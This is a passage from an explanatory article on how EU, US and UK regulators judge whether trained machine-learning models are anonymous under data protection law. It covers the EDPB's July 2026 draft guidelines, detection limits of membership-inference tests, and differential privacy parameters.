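Besides test reports, regulators may consider whether the developer used DP or techniques against overfitting, how the amount of training data compares with the number of weights, and who ran the tests, when and how. None of this evidence is conclusive, and DP is not compulsory. Tests can show resistance to particular attacks, but the law requires an insignificant likelihood of identification by any reasonably likely means. The opinion therefore leaves the regulator to judge whether the evidence meets that standard. If the documentation doesn't support the developer's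 claim, the regulator may find that the developer has breached the GDPR's duty to demonstrate compliance.

### The draft guidelines of July 2026

The EDPB adopted the draft guidelines on 7 July 2026 and took comments until 30 October. No final version appears to have come out by early December, so the details may change. The GDPR itself may also change. In July the law firm SKW Schwarz noted that EU institutions were still discussing amendments to it in a package called the Digital Omnibus, and that the talks touched on the concept of personal data.

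The draft guidelines set three tests for anonymity: no record is unique, nobody can link a record to other data about the same person, and nobody can draw a "specific and meaningful" inference about an individual. The inference test matters most for models. The guidelines treat a model as data condensed into correlations, and they list membership inference as one way to fail it. Their example is a supposedly anonymous dataset from which someone can work out that Alex belongs to a rowing club.

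To decide whether an inference depends on a person's data, the EDPB suggests a comparison that closely resembles the one in DP. Let D be the original data, D′ the same data without John Smith's records, and A the process that produces the release. An inference about John Smith relies on his records if it works only from A(D), and on general information about people if it works equally well from A(D′). By this comparison, the exposure that Humphries and colleagues produced with different populations would not count against a model, since removing any one person would have changed almost nothing.

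Under the draft, a dataset is anonymous only if the likelihood of identification is insignificant for every person in it, and an attack can succeed even if it works on only one person. A method that publishes a single person's membership in the dataset would therefore fail, however good its average score.

The attacker must also be able to tell which guesses are right. In one of the EDPB's examples, someone infers the salaries of all employees in a large organisation but is correct with real confidence about only one and can't tell which, so the inference doesn't break anonymity. LiRA's results on image classifiers met this condition in some cases but not others. When few candidates were members, its accusations were nearly always right against an overconfident model but only about half the time against a well-trained one. The guidelines' standard is "sufficiently high confidence in the circumstances",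 with no percentage, so a regulator need not adopt the 95% that Jebreel and colleagues chose.

A finding of anonymity is also provisional. The EDPB notes that the likelihood of identification typically rises as techniques improve and more outside data become available. If that likelihood is no longer insignificant, the data become personal again and the organisation is accountable for its use of them. The board recommends reassessing the finding periodically and, where it depends on what particular recipients can do, leaving a safety margin for their future abilities.

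### What a test could have detected

The draft requires developers to document their tests but does not explain how to design one or how far to trust the result. Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues (2026) developed their reply to the consultation into *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes*, a position paper from the Swedish research institute RISE. The paper proposes treating an attack test like a laboratory measurement and reporting the smallest leak the test would reliably find (its detection limit), whether it tends to over- or underestimate leakage (its bias), and how uncertain the result is.

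Official guidance sorts the evidence for anonymity into three types. Formal evidence, such as a differential privacy proof, bounds the leakage for any attacker. Empirical evidence comes from attacks, and a failed attack shows only that this particular attack found no leakage. Indirect evidence, such as a small gap between a model's accuracy on training and test data, supports a judgement of anonymity but doesn't measure or bound leakage.

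The main example is a test that examines 1,000 training records and wrongly flags one record in a thousand. Even if the model leaks nothing, the test will flag one record on average. It will flag three or more by chance 8% of the time and four or more 1.9% of the time, so at the usual 5% significance level it takes at least four flags to count as a finding.

Suppose the model does expose some people, and the attack recognises every one of them. To get at least four flags 95% of the time, the expected number must be about 7.7. Roughly one of those is a false alarm, so about seven people, or 0.67% of the records, must be exposed. If fewer are, the test may well report nothing. A larger test detects a smaller share of exposed records, but the number of people it can miss grows:

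| Training records tested | Flags needed for a finding | Detection limit, share of records | Detection limit, people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.67% | about 7 |
| 10,000 | 16 | 0.13% | about 13 |
| 100,000 | 118 | 0.036% | about 36 |

These are the best cases, because real attacks miss some exposed records. If the attack on 1,000 records recognises only one exposed record in ten, the limit rises from 7 people to about 68. The limit also rises if the evaluator has to estimate the FPR. If one of 1,000 non-members is flagged, the evaluator needs seven flags among the members, and the limit is about 12 people even for an attack that misses no exposed records. Since the law protects each person, "no leakage detected" in a test of this size is weak support for a claim of anonymity.

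The choice of settings can bias a test too. In an earlier study by the Brännvall group, one attack found 12.9% of members at an FPR of 1% with 64 reference models. With eight, it found 9.2% when it estimated one variance for all records and 2.7% when it estimated a separate variance for each. A developer who could train only eight reference models might therefore report a much lower privacy risk for the same release.

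Brännvall and colleagues want evaluators to establish these figures in advance on cases with known leakage, as regulated laboratories do. For example, EU rules on drug residues in food allow a screening method only if it wrongly passes at most 5% of samples. Anonymeter, a privacy-testing tool for synthetic data, is a partial precedent. Its developers copied a known share of training records into a release and checked whether the measured risk rose with that share. On two of the datasets, the risk measured by one of the tool's three attacks did not rise with the share.

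The comparison with laboratories has a serious limit. A chemist knows what is in a reference sample, and the next sample behaves in much the same way. A privacy evaluator has to construct the leak, for instance by planting canaries, and then assume that the real exposed records behave like the planted ones. A detection limit also holds only for the kinds of leak the attack can pick up. Against the model that hid membership in one bit of one weight, a loss-based test would flag one record in 1,000 on average, whether the bits exposed nobody or everybody. Brännvall and colleagues accept that their bounds apply only to the tested attack, though their proposal would make it much harder to present a weak test as strong evidence.

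### Guidance in the United States and Britain

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives guidance on evaluating DP claims in SP 800-226. As Brännvall and colleagues summarise it, NIST warns that an audit can't prove that a DP guarantee holds. It treats values of ε below 1 as reasonable, and notes that many deployed systems use values between 1 and 20, though values at the upper end do not always give meaningful protection. It also asks evaluators to check whether a guarantee protects a person or only a record. In SP 800-188, NIST asks government agencies to document that their tests have been validated for the purpose. According to Brännvall and colleagues, neither document explains how to do that.

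The UK's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner, requires a "motivated intruder" test, where the intruder is a reasonably competent person with access to public resources. As in the GDPR standard, the attacker is meant to be plausible, and is far weaker than the all-powerful attacker in a differential privacy proof. Here too, Brännvall and colleagues found no account of how to establish that the test is reliable.

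### Where the law and the all-attacks argument part

Regulators agree with advocates of attack-agnostic metrics that a passed test is evidence about the attacks it included, and that this evidence goes out of date. The legal standard is also wider than any attack suite because it covers all reasonably likely means, including ones the developer did not try. It therefore resembles a worst case over a restricted set of attackers. A suite would be enough only if it contained the strongest attack available to those attackers, and running the suite can't establish that.

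Worst-case metrics and the law differ on attacks that are unlikely, expensive or unknown. A worst-case metric counts an attack however much it costs, while the law discounts attacks whose cost is disproportionate to the attacker's gain. The law can therefore treat a model as anonymous for a recipient with few resources and no outside data, even if its worst-case metric is high.

The EDPB asks developers to account for attacks that nobody has invented by considering "reasonably foreseeable technological developments". Brännvall and colleagues take this to mean that an attack nobody could have foreseen at the time of release lies outside the assessment. They acknowledge that a broader reading is possible, because the draft also describes an approach that tests whether identification is possible even in theory.

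A proof does not automatically satisfy the law either. The draft guidelines don't mention DP, and Brännvall and colleagues know of no data protection authority that has set acceptable values for its parameters. The closest the draft comes is a footnote about whether a release leads to a "significantly different" belief about a person. The draft does not specify whether that includes the limited rise in suspicion that pure DP allows at ε = 1, or only something like the near-certainty it allows at ε = 8.

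The difference matters most for releases that nobody can take back. A company that hosts a model can restrict access or withdraw the service when a stronger attack appears, although it can't recall answers it has already given. If a hospital has published the weights, the model may become personal data again under the GDPR while copies remain on other people's computers. Brännvall and colleagues suggest testing such a model against an attacker who knows more than the developer expects, but they point out that this margin may not cover an attacker with a better method. To cover that attacker, the hospital would need to obtain, before publishing the weights, a bound that does not depend on the attack.
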